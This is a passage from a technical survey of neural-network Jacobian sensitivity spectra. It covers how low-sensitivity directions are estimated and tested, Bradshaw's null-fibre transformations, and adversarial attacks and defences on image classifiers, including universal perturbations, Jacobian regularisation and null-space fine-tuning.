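Averaging $J$ itself doesn't work, because positive and negative derivatives can cancel. If $f(x)=\tfrac12x^2$ and $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the average derivative is zero even though the output depends entirely on $x$. The Jacobian lens, a tool for interpreting language models, averages $J$ over many texts and positions. Ostrow and colleagues explain that the gain of this averaged Jacobian along $v$ is the product of the response's average size, its consistency across positions in the text, and its consistency across texts. A low gain may therefore come from a large response that keeps changing sign.

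Their appendix has an example that also helps explain $J^\top J$. Every Jacobian in it has the same singular vectors and the same steeply falling list of gains, but the gains are assigned to the vectors in a new random order each time. The averaged Jacobian therefore has equal gains in all directions. Averaging $J^\top J$ also gives a flat spectrum, which correctly shows that no direction has consistently low sensitivity. Each direction has a small gain at most inputs and a large one at a few, even though the network has low sensitivity to most directions at any given input.

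*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the internal layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In layers with thousands of dimensions, a few dozen directions accounted for nearly all of the mean squared gradient of the loss.

For a 224×224 colour image, $C$ has 22.7 billion entries, so their algorithm saves memory by storing only $r$ columns, starting with $r$ gradients. It computes their singular value decomposition, subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values so that one column becomes zero, puts a new gradient in that column, and repeats. This retains the most sensitive directions, and the low-sensitivity subspace consists of all directions perpendicular to them. For models that provide no gradients, *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (Constantine, 2015) estimates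 the same eigenvectors from linear measurements of the gradient, such as its components along a few chosen directions.

### Raw scores or probabilities

A classifier's raw scores $s$ and its probabilities $p$ have different Jacobians. Fisher information offers a way to weight the scores by their effect on the probabilities. If $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the scores, the Fisher matrix is

$$F=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla\log p_k\,\nabla\log p_k^\top=J_s^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J_s .$$

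For a small change $\delta$, the quantity $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A change that raises every score by the same amount contributes nothing, because softmax removes it. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes Fisher information as a measure of model robustness. Directions shared by a sample can be found by averaging $F$ over the inputs and taking the eigenvectors of the average, as with $J^\top J$.

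The weighting has the serious drawback of shrinking $F$ when the network is confident. With two classes, $F=p(1-p)\,gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the gap between the scores. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the scores are equal. When the gap is 10, the top probability is 0.99995 and the factor is 0.000045, so $F$ is about 5,500 times smaller for the same $g$.

Suppose the gap between the top two raw scores is 10 and shrinks by 4 for each unit step along some direction. The Jacobian of the probabilities predicts that three units will lower the top probability by 0.0005, but the gap actually falls to −2, the answer flips, and the probability drops to 0.12. Anyone relying only on that Jacobian would have classed the direction as safe. The raw scores, or better, the differences between them, are the right choice for finding directions that preserve an answer. Fisher weighting suits uses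 that depend on the probabilities themselves, provided the steps are small.

The loss gradient, which Cui and colleagues used, saturates in the same way. It is close to zero wherever the network is correct with high confidence, so misclassified and low-confidence inputs dominate the average.

Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities along curves through the input space and found that trained networks were less sensitive near training images than away from them. Saturation would explain part of this effect, because networks that classify every training image correctly tend to be confident near those images. It can't explain all of it, because the curves also crossed fewer boundaries between linear regions near the data, and that count doesn't involve the softmax. The Jacobian of the probabilities was a better predictor of how well a network does on new images than the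 Jacobian of the scores.

### How many inputs, and where to cut

To estimate the $k$ largest eigenvalues, Constantine and Gleich recommend $N=\alpha k\log n$ inputs, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 10. For ten eigenvalues this gives about 130 to 670 inputs for a 784-pixel digit, and only 240 to 1,200 for a 224×224 colour photograph.

These numbers apply to the sensitive directions. The recommendation rests on a bound in which the number of samples that guarantees a given relative accuracy for $\lambda_k$ grows with $(\lambda_1/\lambda_k)^2$. For gains of 3 and 0.1, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 900, so the bound differs by a factor of 810,000. Far fewer samples may be enough, but small eigenvalues clearly need more samples than large ones to reach the same relative accuracy.

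A small sample also makes the network appear to ignore directions that it doesn't. The stacked Jacobians of $N$ inputs have $Nm$ rows, so if $Nm<n$, at least $n-Nm$ eigenvalues of $\hat C$ are exactly zero for any network. Fifty digits and ten scores give 500 rows, which leaves at least 284 zero eigenvalues out of 784. If each Jacobian is close to rank one, as Walker and colleagues found for high-capacity classifiers, the fifty digits contribute only about fifty directions, and more than 700 eigenvalues are near zero. Many of these directions would have substantial gain at new inputs.

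There are three common rules for the cut-off:

- An absolute tolerance keeps every direction whose gain is below a fixed number. *SiNGER* (2025) linearises the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer and, with a tolerance of 0.05, finds a 45-dimensional tail out of 1,024 dimensions in one case.
- A share of the total treats as active the fewest directions that account for, say, 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Cui and colleagues define their cut-off this way. Their working formula takes the square root of both sums, however, so a nominal 95% is really 90%.
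- The largest gap puts the cut where consecutive eigenvalues differ most. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends this rule, as do Constantine and Gleich.

Choosing a cut at a large gap between eigenvalues makes the estimated subspace less sensitive to sampling error. If the error in $\hat C$ is at most $\varepsilon\lambda_1$ and small compared with the gap, the distance between the true and estimated subspaces is at most $4\lambda_1\varepsilon/(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})$. When the cut falls between two nearly equal eigenvalues, the estimated subspace can therefore change considerably from one sample to another.

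Constantine and Gleich use the bootstrap to check whether a gap between eigenvalues is real. They draw $N$ gradients with replacement from the $N$ they have already computed, recompute the eigenvalues, and repeat this 100 to 10,000 times. A gap between the resulting intervals suggests that the gap is real, and the distance between the original subspace and each resampled one (from 0 to 1) shows how stable the cut is. The bootstrap can't reveal kinds of input missing from the sample.

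Directions below a gap may still be sensitive. Gains of 100 and 10 are far apart, for example, but a gain of 10 could be enough to ruin the output. A sensible procedure is to set the tolerance first, based on how much change in the scores is acceptable for the application, and then move the cut to the nearest clear gap below that tolerance.

### Tests on fresh inputs

Estimated directions fit the inputs that produced them better than they fit others, so the test needs inputs that played no part in the estimate:

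1. Choose the step length that the application will use.
2. On each fresh input, take steps of that length in random combinations of the low-sensitivity directions.
3. Take equally long steps in random directions of the whole input space, and along the principal components of the data with the lowest variance.
4. Record the change in the raw scores each time, and compare the worst cases as well as the averages.

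Random directions are too weak as the only baseline. A random step usually has components along all the Jacobian's singular directions, including those with the largest gains, so even a mediocre estimate that avoids the top few will change the output less.

Principal components are a different kind of comparison because they depend on the data and not on the network. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x)=x_1-x_2-1$, for points spread evenly over a unit square. The gradient is always $(1,-1)$, so the active direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The leading principal component of the uncentred data is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, along which $f$ doesn't change. With the usual centring, both directions have the same variance and there is no leading component. If moving real inputs along their lowest-variance components changes the network's output as little as moving them along the directions from the Jacobian,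 then computing the Jacobian has gained nothing.

Ostrow and colleagues compared the most sensitive directions with random directions and principal components. They estimated 50 directions per model from the Jacobian on 512 Wikipedia articles and tested them on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, these directions had a larger and more consistent effect than random ones. Principal components came much closer, and in one model they matched the Jacobian's directions in average effect after the fifth direction. To pass a similar test, the least sensitive directions would need to have a smaller effect than both random directions and principal components.

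### Spectra measured in recent models

In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, a few directions dominate. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* reports rapidly falling gains for three image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, but nearly equal leading gains for a fourth, Barlow Twins. Even with a flat spectrum, an encoder that turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 numbers is insensitive to at least 148,480 input dimensions to first order.

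Image generators that remove noise step by step have as many outputs as inputs, so their Jacobians need not have a null space. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) computed the 100 largest eigenvalues for one such model and nevertheless found that they decayed exponentially. Among three models, those expected to perform better had larger leading eigenvalues.

For language models, the measured input is usually the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block reads and adds to. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every block in three models and multiplied them together. They summarised the product by its effective rank,

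$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ gains are equal and the rest are zero. It was 6.7 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 out of 2,560 for Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo 3 7B it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. (The paper describes this fall as two orders of magnitude, but it is roughly eightfold.) Training therefore produced much of the concentration.

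Their claim that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end" is too strong. Effective rank measures how unequal the gains are, not whether the small ones are negligible. A matrix with one gain of 100 and 999 gains of 1 has an effective rank of 2.5, even though every direction has a gain of at least 1. They also ran each block on a single token in isolation, so the product leaves out any effect tokens have on each other through attention.

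*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the "detached" Jacobians of models with 3 to 70 billion parameters have extremely low rank. A detached Jacobian treats some nonlinear factors as constants, so it is not the network's true derivative. For example, if a layer computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$ is treated as constant, the detached derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero, while the true derivative is $x_2$. Low rank in a detached Jacobian is therefore weak evidence that a change in the input would leave the output unchanged.

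### How far a direction holds

The Jacobian describes an infinitesimal step, and applications need finite ones. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.5\,x_2^2$$

at the origin, where the Jacobian is $(1,0)$. The second axis has no first-order effect. A step of 0.1 along it changes $f$ by 0.005, but a step of 2 changes it by 2. Moving $x_1$ by −2 restores the original value.

For a smooth function with one output, a step of length $t$ along a unit vector $v$ has the effect

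$$f(x+tv)-f(x)=t\,Jv+\tfrac12t^2\,v^\top Hv+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If $Jv=0$, keeping the change below a tolerance $\tau$ requires a step no longer than about $\sqrt{2\tau/|v^\top Hv|}$. In the example, a tolerance of 0.005 allows a step of 0.1. There is no need to compute $H$: running the network at $x+tv$ and $x-tv$ gives the curvature as $[f(x+tv)+f(x-tv)-2f(x)]/t^2$.

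Halving the step shows whether an unwanted change in the output comes from curvature or from the first-order term. If the change falls to a quarter, curvature is the cause and a shorter step will help. If it falls only to a half, $v$ still has some first-order gain. With a ReLU network, a single short test step may make $v$ look better than it is, because the step can stay inside one linear region.

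For longer moves, Bradshaw steps along the kernel of the Jacobian (its null space) and then corrects the error with Newton's method. If the output is off by $r$ at the current point and $J$ is the Jacobian there, the correction is

$$\Delta=-r\,\frac{J^\top}{\|J\|^2}.$$

This is the shortest move that cancels the error to first order. With several outputs, the corresponding formula is $\Delta=-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}r$. If a correction makes the error worse, Bradshaw halves it and tries again. Close to a solution, each correction roughly squares the error. Starting from a step of 2 along the second axis, the example goes as follows:

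| Corrections made | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Error in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.400 | 1.200 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.531 | 1.043 | 0.012 |
| 3 | −0.537 | 1.036 | 0.00002 |

The shortest correction undoes almost half of the original step, bringing $x_2$ back to 1.036. Keeping the whole change in $x_2$, perhaps because it disguises the data, requires a longer correction along $x_1$ alone. The method also needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Text can't, so work on disguising prompts uses a learned search for changes that have little effect on the output.

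Bradshaw applies the method to transformations such as rotations by taking the Jacobian with respect to the transformation's parameters. A rotation in three dimensions has three parameters, so a network with one output has a 1×3 Jacobian, and at a typical input a two-dimensional family of rotations leaves the output unchanged. He calls the full set of such transformations at a given input the null fibre. The rotations that leave the output unchanged at every input form a much smaller set, which often contains only the rotation by zero degrees.

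In general, $d$ parameters and $m$ outputs leave $d-m$ dimensions. That count guarantees nothing for rotations of an image whose classifier returns ten scores.

### Rotated molecules and distorted digits

A molecule's true energy doesn't depend on its orientation, but Bradshaw deliberately chose a network without this symmetry for his molecular experiment. He estimates that finding one rotation that leaves the network's output unchanged takes roughly ten model evaluations. The first gradient takes one, and each of the three to five corrections that follow takes a forward and a backward pass. In practice, finding 100 distinct rotations took 2,935 passes, or about 29 each. Their median error was below $10^{-11}$ electronvolts, while the best 100 of 10,000 random rotations had errors of up to 68 electronvolts.

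The rotations preserved the networks' predictions very precisely, but those predictions were rather inaccurate. Two networks of this kind had test errors of about 336 and 338 electronvolts.

The low-sensitivity rotations were specific to each network, even though Bradshaw trained both on the same data, with different random starting weights. Rotations that barely changed the first network's predictions changed the second's by a median of 401 electronvolts, about as much as random rotations did. In 1,000 simulated tests of whether someone held a particular network, with a tolerance of 0.01 electronvolts, rotations computed from the right network passed more than 99% of the time, compared with about 3% for those computed from the wrong one. Nearly all the passes from the wrong network happened because the rotation was too small to have much effect on either network.

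In his second experiment, Bradshaw mapped handwritten digits onto a sphere and distorted them with Möbius transformations, which preserve angles but can squeeze most of the picture towards one point. These transformations have six parameters, too few to guarantee that all ten scores stay fixed. He therefore drew transformations at random and kept those that preserved the predicted digit, so the results don't test the Newton method.

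All 200 test digits had a strong distortion that preserved the prediction. The correlation between original and distorted pixels fell to −0.02. Gaussian noise that reduced the correlation as much preserved only 7.5% of predictions. A separate network trained on undistorted digits was 99.5% accurate on those but only 54% accurate on distorted ones. That is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, and an attacker who trained on distorted digits might do better. Rotating molecules, which leaves all distances between atoms unchanged, hid much less. An attacking network's error in estimating a molecule's size rose only from 0.032 to 0.098 ångströms.

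Bradshaw also tested whether transformations computed in advance could serve someone without access to the model. For each new input, he reused the transformation stored for the most similar of a set of reference inputs. With 500 reference molecules this failed, with a median error of 314 electronvolts, because the nearest reference was usually too different. Two hundred reference digits covered their much narrower range better:

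| What had to stay the same | Stored transformation | Random transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted digit, out of ten | 51.5% | 11% |
| Which of the scores for 1 and 2 is higher | 95.5% | 62.5% |
| Which of the scores for 3 and 8 is higher | 80% | 48.5% |

For the quarter of digits closest to a reference, the predicted digit stayed the same 84% of the time. A low-sensitivity direction at one input can therefore remain one at a nearby input, but how close the two inputs must be has to be measured.

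### Checking the answer

For a classifier, the size of a change in the scores matters only in relation to the gap between the top two answers. Let $a$ be the winning class and $b$ a rival. A change $\delta$ alters the gap $s_a-s_b$ by approximately

$$(J_a-J_b)\,\delta ,$$

where $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the rows of the score Jacobian for those classes. If $\delta=Bz$, where the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions and the entries of $z$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in the gap has standard deviation $\sigma\|(J_a-J_b)B\|$. Dividing the gap by this number gives the safety margin. With Gaussian noise and a margin of four standard deviations, the rival overtakes about once in 30,000 draws, as long as the linear approximation holds. With 1,000 classes all at that margin, the chance that at least one overtakes could be as high as 3%.

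Moving an input along one direction can change the prediction to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the predicted class's score is 2 above that of the runner-up, $b$, and 3 above that of another class, $c$. Each unit step along a direction that appears to have low sensitivity reduces the first gap by 0.1 and the second by 1. After five steps, the original class still leads $b$ by 1.5, but $c$ leads the original class by 2. The calculation should therefore include every class whose score is reasonably close to the highest.

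This estimate is used to choose a step length before running anything. The final check is to run the network on the changed input, in the form and numerical precision the recipient will use, and compare all the raw scores with the originals. If the largest change in any gap between the top score and another score is, for example, a tenth of the smallest gap, small further disturbances such as rounding are unlikely to change the answer. An accuracy test alone would miss a gap that shrank from 5 to 0.1 without changing the label, even though this leaves almost no room for error.

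If a recipient reads only two of the network's scores, the gap to check is the one between them, which may not be the gap that decides the label. In Bradshaw's test with the digits 1 and 2, only 28% of the distorted images kept their original label among the ten classes, but the order of the scores for 1 and 2 stayed the same in 95.5% of cases.

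## Using the sensitivity spectrum to attack and to harden networks

An adversarial perturbation has to be small and still make the network's answer wrong, so attackers use the most sensitive directions, those with the largest gains. Defenders try to reduce those gains or to make the network ignore more of its input.

### The most damaging small change

Write a small change as a combination of the Jacobian's singular vectors, $\delta=\sum_i c_iv_i$. Its effect on the output is then approximately

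$$\|J\delta\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2c_i^2\le\sigma_1^2\|\delta\|^2 ,$$

with equality when $\delta$ lies along the top singular vector. Among all changes of length $\epsilon$, that one moves the output furthest, by about $\sigma_1\epsilon$.

The input direction that changes a classifier's output most may not change its prediction. Suppose the two scores of a classifier are $10x_1+x_2$ and $10x_1-x_2$. The gains are 14.1 along the first axis and 1.4 along the second. A step along the first axis changes both scores equally, so only a step along the second can change the prediction.

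To flip a label, the attacker needs the gradient $g$ of the gap between the winning score and a rival's. If the scores are linear, the shortest change that closes the gap points along $-g$ and has length gap$/\|g\|$. With several rivals, the attacker works this out for each one and uses the shortest. (The vector $g$ is still a top singular vector, but of the one-row Jacobian of the gap.)

The best attack direction also depends on how we measure the size of the perturbation. Many attacks limit the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean length. The strongest first-order attack then changes every pixel by the maximum amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step using the gradient of the loss.

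### Attacks confined to a subspace

Suppose an attacker can move only within an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much longer the attack must be if the subspace is random. For a linear classifier, only the projection of $g$ onto the subspace helps the attacker, so the shortest attack has length gap$/\|Pg\|$, where $P$ is the projection. A random subspace captures about $m/d$ of the squared length of $g$, which gives

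$$\|r_S\|\approx\sqrt{\frac dm}\,\|r\| ,$$

where $r$ is the shortest unrestricted attack and $r_S$ the shortest one inside the subspace.

A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 dimensions. An attacker confined to a random 1% of them, about 1,505, needs a change only $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. The shortest attacks on ordinary classifiers are so small that a change ten times as long may still be invisible. For an attacker confined to a single random direction, the factor is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388$, which explains why random noise so rarely fools a classifier that a tiny deliberate change can fool.

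The formula worked well on real networks. Fawzi and colleagues averaged the ratio of actual to predicted length over 1,000 images per network. With 1% of the dimensions, the average was 1.04 for two ImageNet classifiers and 1.10 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

If the decision boundary is curved, the proof holds only when the curvature is small. At 1% of the dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times its distance from the image, and even then the guaranteed range widens to between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the predicted length. The evidence that real boundaries are this flat comes from plots of two-dimensional slices, because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

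This limits any defence that blocks directions without regard to the network. Blocking a random 99% of them makes the shortest attack only ten times longer, whereas blocking the single direction $g$ would stop every first-order attack on that gap. The formula doesn't apply to a low-sensitivity subspace, because such a subspace isn't chosen at random. No attack confined to an exact null space works, however long it is.

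### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far need a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation could fool the image classifiers of the time on most photographs. The paper's algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it, and shrinks the total back to the permitted size.

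A perturbation computed from 10,000 images and limited to 10 brightness levels out of 255 changed the predicted label for 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on the network. This share is called the fooling rate. The perturbation computed for one network, VGG-19, also fooled five others on more than half of the photographs.

To explain this, they computed the shortest attack on each of many images, scaled each attack to length one, and made these vectors the columns of a matrix. Each column is perpendicular to the decision boundary near its image. For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the singular values of this matrix fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. So the boundaries near different photographs have similar perpendicular directions, and a fairly small subspace contains most of these directions.

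A random vector of length 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, fooled the network on 38% of new images when it was drawn from the span of the top 100 singular vectors. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled it on 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

A rough calculation shows that 38% is plausible. The same paper estimates that, for most images, a random vector must be about 20,000 long to reach the boundary, which by the square-root formula puts the boundary about 50 away. If every boundary's perpendicular lay in the 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector of length 2,000 in that subspace would typically have a component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100}=200$ along the perpendicular, in either direction. The component towards the boundary would exceed 50 about 40% of the time. The close match with 38% is partly luck, since images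 lie at different distances from the boundary and have more than one boundary nearby.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, got universal perturbations directly from Jacobians, using only 64 images. They chose a hidden layer, stacked its Jacobians for all 64 images into one tall matrix $J$, and looked for the $v$ that maximises $\|Jv\|_q$ while no entry of $v$ exceeds a fixed size. Here $\|u\|_q=(\sum_i|u_i|^q)^{1/q}$, and they used $q=10$, which gives most of the weight to the largest changes in the layer. The solution is a generalised singular vector, and a variant of the power iteration finds it:

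1. Start with a random $v$ and compute $u=Jv$.
2. Replace each entry $u_i$ by $|u_i|^{q-1}$, keeping its sign.
3. Multiply the result by $J^\top$ and keep only the signs of the entries. This is the new $v$.
4. Repeat until $v$ settles, then scale it to the permitted size.

For an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, but the iteration needs only products with $J$ and $J^\top$. At a perturbation size of 10 brightness levels, the best perturbations had fooling rates of 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50, again on 50,000 photographs. For VGG-19, 16 images were enough to reach 56%.

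A larger singular value did not reliably mean a stronger attack. In VGG-19, one layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%, while a later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and a fooling rate of 52%. This can happen because rescaling the weights can change a layer's singular values without changing the network's output.

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) changes the iteration so that each round sets all but the largest entries to zero. With 256 images and changes to 5% of the pixels, the fooling rate was 95% for ResNet-152, 53% for the vision transformer ViT-base, and 15% for EfficientNet-B3. The older method, which changes every pixel, reached 36%, 26% and 13% on the same models.

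That comparison favours the sparse attack, however, because it could change a pixel by the full range from black to white, while the older method could change each one by only 10/255 of that range. A sparse perturbation that uses its whole allowance therefore has about 5.7 times the Euclidean length ($\sqrt{0.05}$ against 10/255, each multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values). The result shows that attackers can do a lot with few pixels if visible specks are acceptable, but not that sparse directions are more sensitive.

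### When a few inputs carry most of the sensitivity

Whether changing a few inputs is enough depends on how the network's sensitivity is spread across them. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, proposed a measure of this for neural operators, which are networks that stand in for slow physics simulations. Let $s_i$ be the length of column $i$ of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the whole output responds to input $i$. The effective perturbation dimension is

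$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 if only one input matters, and the number of inputs if they all matter equally.

Among four models of a heat exchanger with 102 inputs each, this measure was 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet, and about 31 and 32 for NOMAD and MIMONet. All four were about equally accurate on ordinary inputs. S-DeepONet was the easiest to mislead by changing a few inputs, although the measure might suggest that POD-DeepONet would be.

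Roy and colleagues explain this with a second factor, the size of the sensitivity, which they measure by average column length. This average is lowest for POD-DeepONet, at 0.0003, compared with 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for the others. But it includes about a hundred inputs that have almost no effect on POD-DeepONet, and it will be low for any model whose sensitivity is concentrated. Combining the two published figures gives a root sum of squares of roughly 0.030 for POD-DeepONet and 0.039 to 0.042 for the other three, a much smaller difference.

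Their other explanation is more convincing. POD-DeepONet builds every output from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the output can get, and once its one sensitive input has reached its limit, changing other inputs adds almost no error.

The effective perturbation dimension counts individual inputs, not directions. A network that outputs the sum of its 102 inputs has an effective dimension of 102, but its Jacobian has rank one, so its output doesn't change along 101 independent directions. The effective dimension is useful for judging attacks on a few sensors or pixels, while the Jacobian's singular values are useful for judging attacks that can change every input slightly.

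### The effective and idle parts of an attack

An adversarial perturbation can also be split into the two perpendicular parts described earlier. A layer passes on the effective part, while the idle part has no effect on its output. By changing only the idle part, an attacker can turn one successful perturbation into infinitely many others, as large as desired, that fool the network equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a perturbation's size is not the decisive factor in an attack.

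An idle part can only increase an attack's Euclidean length, so the shortest successful attack has no idle part, and its length is still a sound measure of robustness. It would be a mistake, however, to rank two given perturbations by length, or to conclude from a network's tolerance of one large perturbation that it tolerates smaller ones.

If we measure size by the largest pixel change, an idle part can help the attacker. Suppose a layer computes $2x_1+x_2$ and the attack has to raise this by 5. The effective part alone is $(2,1)$, with a largest change of 2. Adding the idle change $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ gives $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$, which has the same effect with a largest change of about 1.67. A defender who removed the idle part before measuring the attack would overestimate the attack's size.

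Attacks change the output more than noise does mostly because the layer passes on some directions more strongly than others, not because it ignores some entirely. In the modified ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested, 512 of the 3,072 input dimensions are idle. Random noise loses about a sixth of its squared length to them, so its effective part is still 91% as long as the whole. At the smallest size tested, however, the adversarial perturbation moved the output about 50 times as far as the noise did, and unequal gains among the directions the layer passes on account for nearly all of that gap. A fair comparison of perturbations therefore has to use the whole spectrum, for example by comparing $\|J\delta\|$, and not just the division into used and ignored directions.

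### Penalising the Jacobian during training

The most direct defence is to train the network to have smaller gains. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at each training input to the loss. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) uses the squared norm:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}+\lambda\|J\|_F^2 .$$

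The squared norm is the sum of the squared gains, so it is at least $\sigma_1^2$, and reducing it far enough also limits the worst case. The 2019 paper illustrates the effect with a cross-section of a digit classifier's input space, where the penalty enlarges the regions of constant prediction.

A random projection avoids computing all of $J$ at every training step. If $v$ is a random unit vector with one entry for each of the $K$ outputs, then

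$$\|J\|_F^2=K\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top v\|^2 ,$$

and one backward pass gives $J^\top v$. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that a single random vector per training step is enough in practice. (The formula printed there leaves out the factor $K$, which makes no difference to training because $\lambda$ can absorb it.) Changing the weights to reduce the penalty then requires differentiating through that backward pass, so each training step still costs noticeably more than usual.

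The penalty acts mainly on the largest gains in the spectrum. The derivative of $\sigma^2$ is $2\sigma$, so the penalty pushes down 30 times harder on a gain of 3 than on a gain of 0.1. A defender wants this, but the penalty does little to turn a low-sensitivity direction into one that has exactly zero effect on the network's output.

The penalty can only reduce the gains so far. If the gap between two scores has to go from +5 at one image to −5 at another two units away, it must fall by an average of 5 per unit along the line between them, however strong the penalty. A network could also lower the penalty by halving all its scores. This would halve every gain but leave each decision boundary where it was, so attacks would be no harder. The classification loss discourages this by favoring large gaps, but a falling Jacobian norm alone is not evidence of robustness. The gap divided by the length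 of its gradient is a better measure.

A penalty at the training inputs also does not prevent steep gradients a short distance away. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) combines the Jacobian norm with a selective penalty on input gradients, partly to make the network's predictions easier to interpret. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested penalising the Jacobians of early hidden layers, where their universal perturbations were strongest, but left the experiment to future work.

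### Fine-tuning a vision transformer to ignore more

Liu and colleagues tried to harden vision transformers using the low-sensitivity end of the spectrum. They looked for large changes that a trained model already tolerated, trained it to tolerate them better, and then looked for larger ones.

The noise goes into the patch embeddings, so it reaches directions that the layers after the patch projection ignore. Each round has two stages. The first finds a noise vector $v$:

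1. Start with random entries between −3 and 3, which is large enough to disturb the predictions.
2. Run a batch of 128 images with and without $v$, using the same $v$ for every image.
3. Stop if the average squared difference between the two sets of probabilities is below $\epsilon=0.03$.
4. Otherwise, adjust $v$ by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of raw scores, and return to step 2 with a new batch.

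Since the search starts with large noise and stops as soon as the effect is small enough, it tends to return noise close to the largest the model tolerates. In the second stage, the model trains for 40 steps on each batch with and without $v$, using the correct label in both cases. The procedure runs for 20 rounds. It uses only about a tenth of the ImageNet training images but takes as much computing time as eight passes through the full training set, mostly to find the noise.

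In a preliminary experiment, shuffling the entries of a learned noise vector, which changes its direction but not its length, badly damaged the model's predictions. The model's tolerance therefore depended on the noise's direction. During fine-tuning, the noise that passed the test also grew longer, which suggests that the set of tolerated changes was growing.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the smaller of the two models they tested. Madry and TRADES are two standard forms of adversarial training, which generate attacks during training and teach the network to resist them. DamageNet is a fixed set of adversarial images, ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of them.

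| Fine-tuning of ViT-S | Clean images | FGSM | DamageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 14.3 |
| Random Gaussian noise | not reported | 23.2 | 29.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| Learned null-space noise | 77.5 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 41.6 | 25.7 |
| Madry | 70.5 | 39.4 | 49.9 | 39.0 | 21.4 |
| TRADES | 74.0 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 40.9 | 26.4 |

Learned noise almost doubled the accuracy under FGSM, but random noise gave about three quarters of that gain. Adversarial training did far better. The FGSM attack was also very weak, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Accuracy rose only from 4.6% to 9.4% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises its perturbation over many steps.

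The improvement against attacks is modest, plausibly because the learned noise lies in directions that already have little effect. Training on it does not directly reduce the network's largest gains, which attackers use. Random noise, by contrast, has some component along every direction, including the most sensitive ones.

The results are more impressive on drawings and renderings, where learned noise added 7 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 11 on ImageNet-Sketch, while random noise barely helped. Learned noise also gave higher accuracy on clean images. But random noise did slightly better than learned noise on images degraded by fog, blur and similar effects. The reported comparisons don't include the same amount of fine-tuning without noise, so some of the improvement may come from further training.

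For the larger ViT-B, learned noise raised clean accuracy from 77.7% to 81.4% and accuracy under FGSM from 25.7% to 36.5%. When the model had already undergone a different form of adversarial training, accuracy under FGSM rose only from 48.8% to 49.0%. Null-space fine-tuning takes little compute, but it is at best a supplement to other defences against attackers. The case for using it to handle unusual images is stronger.

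### Certified robustness through projection

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Certified methods prove that no change to the input within a given region alters the prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that training a network directly against the worst change in a region is intractable because the possible changes form a continuous, high-dimensional set and the search over networks isn't convex.

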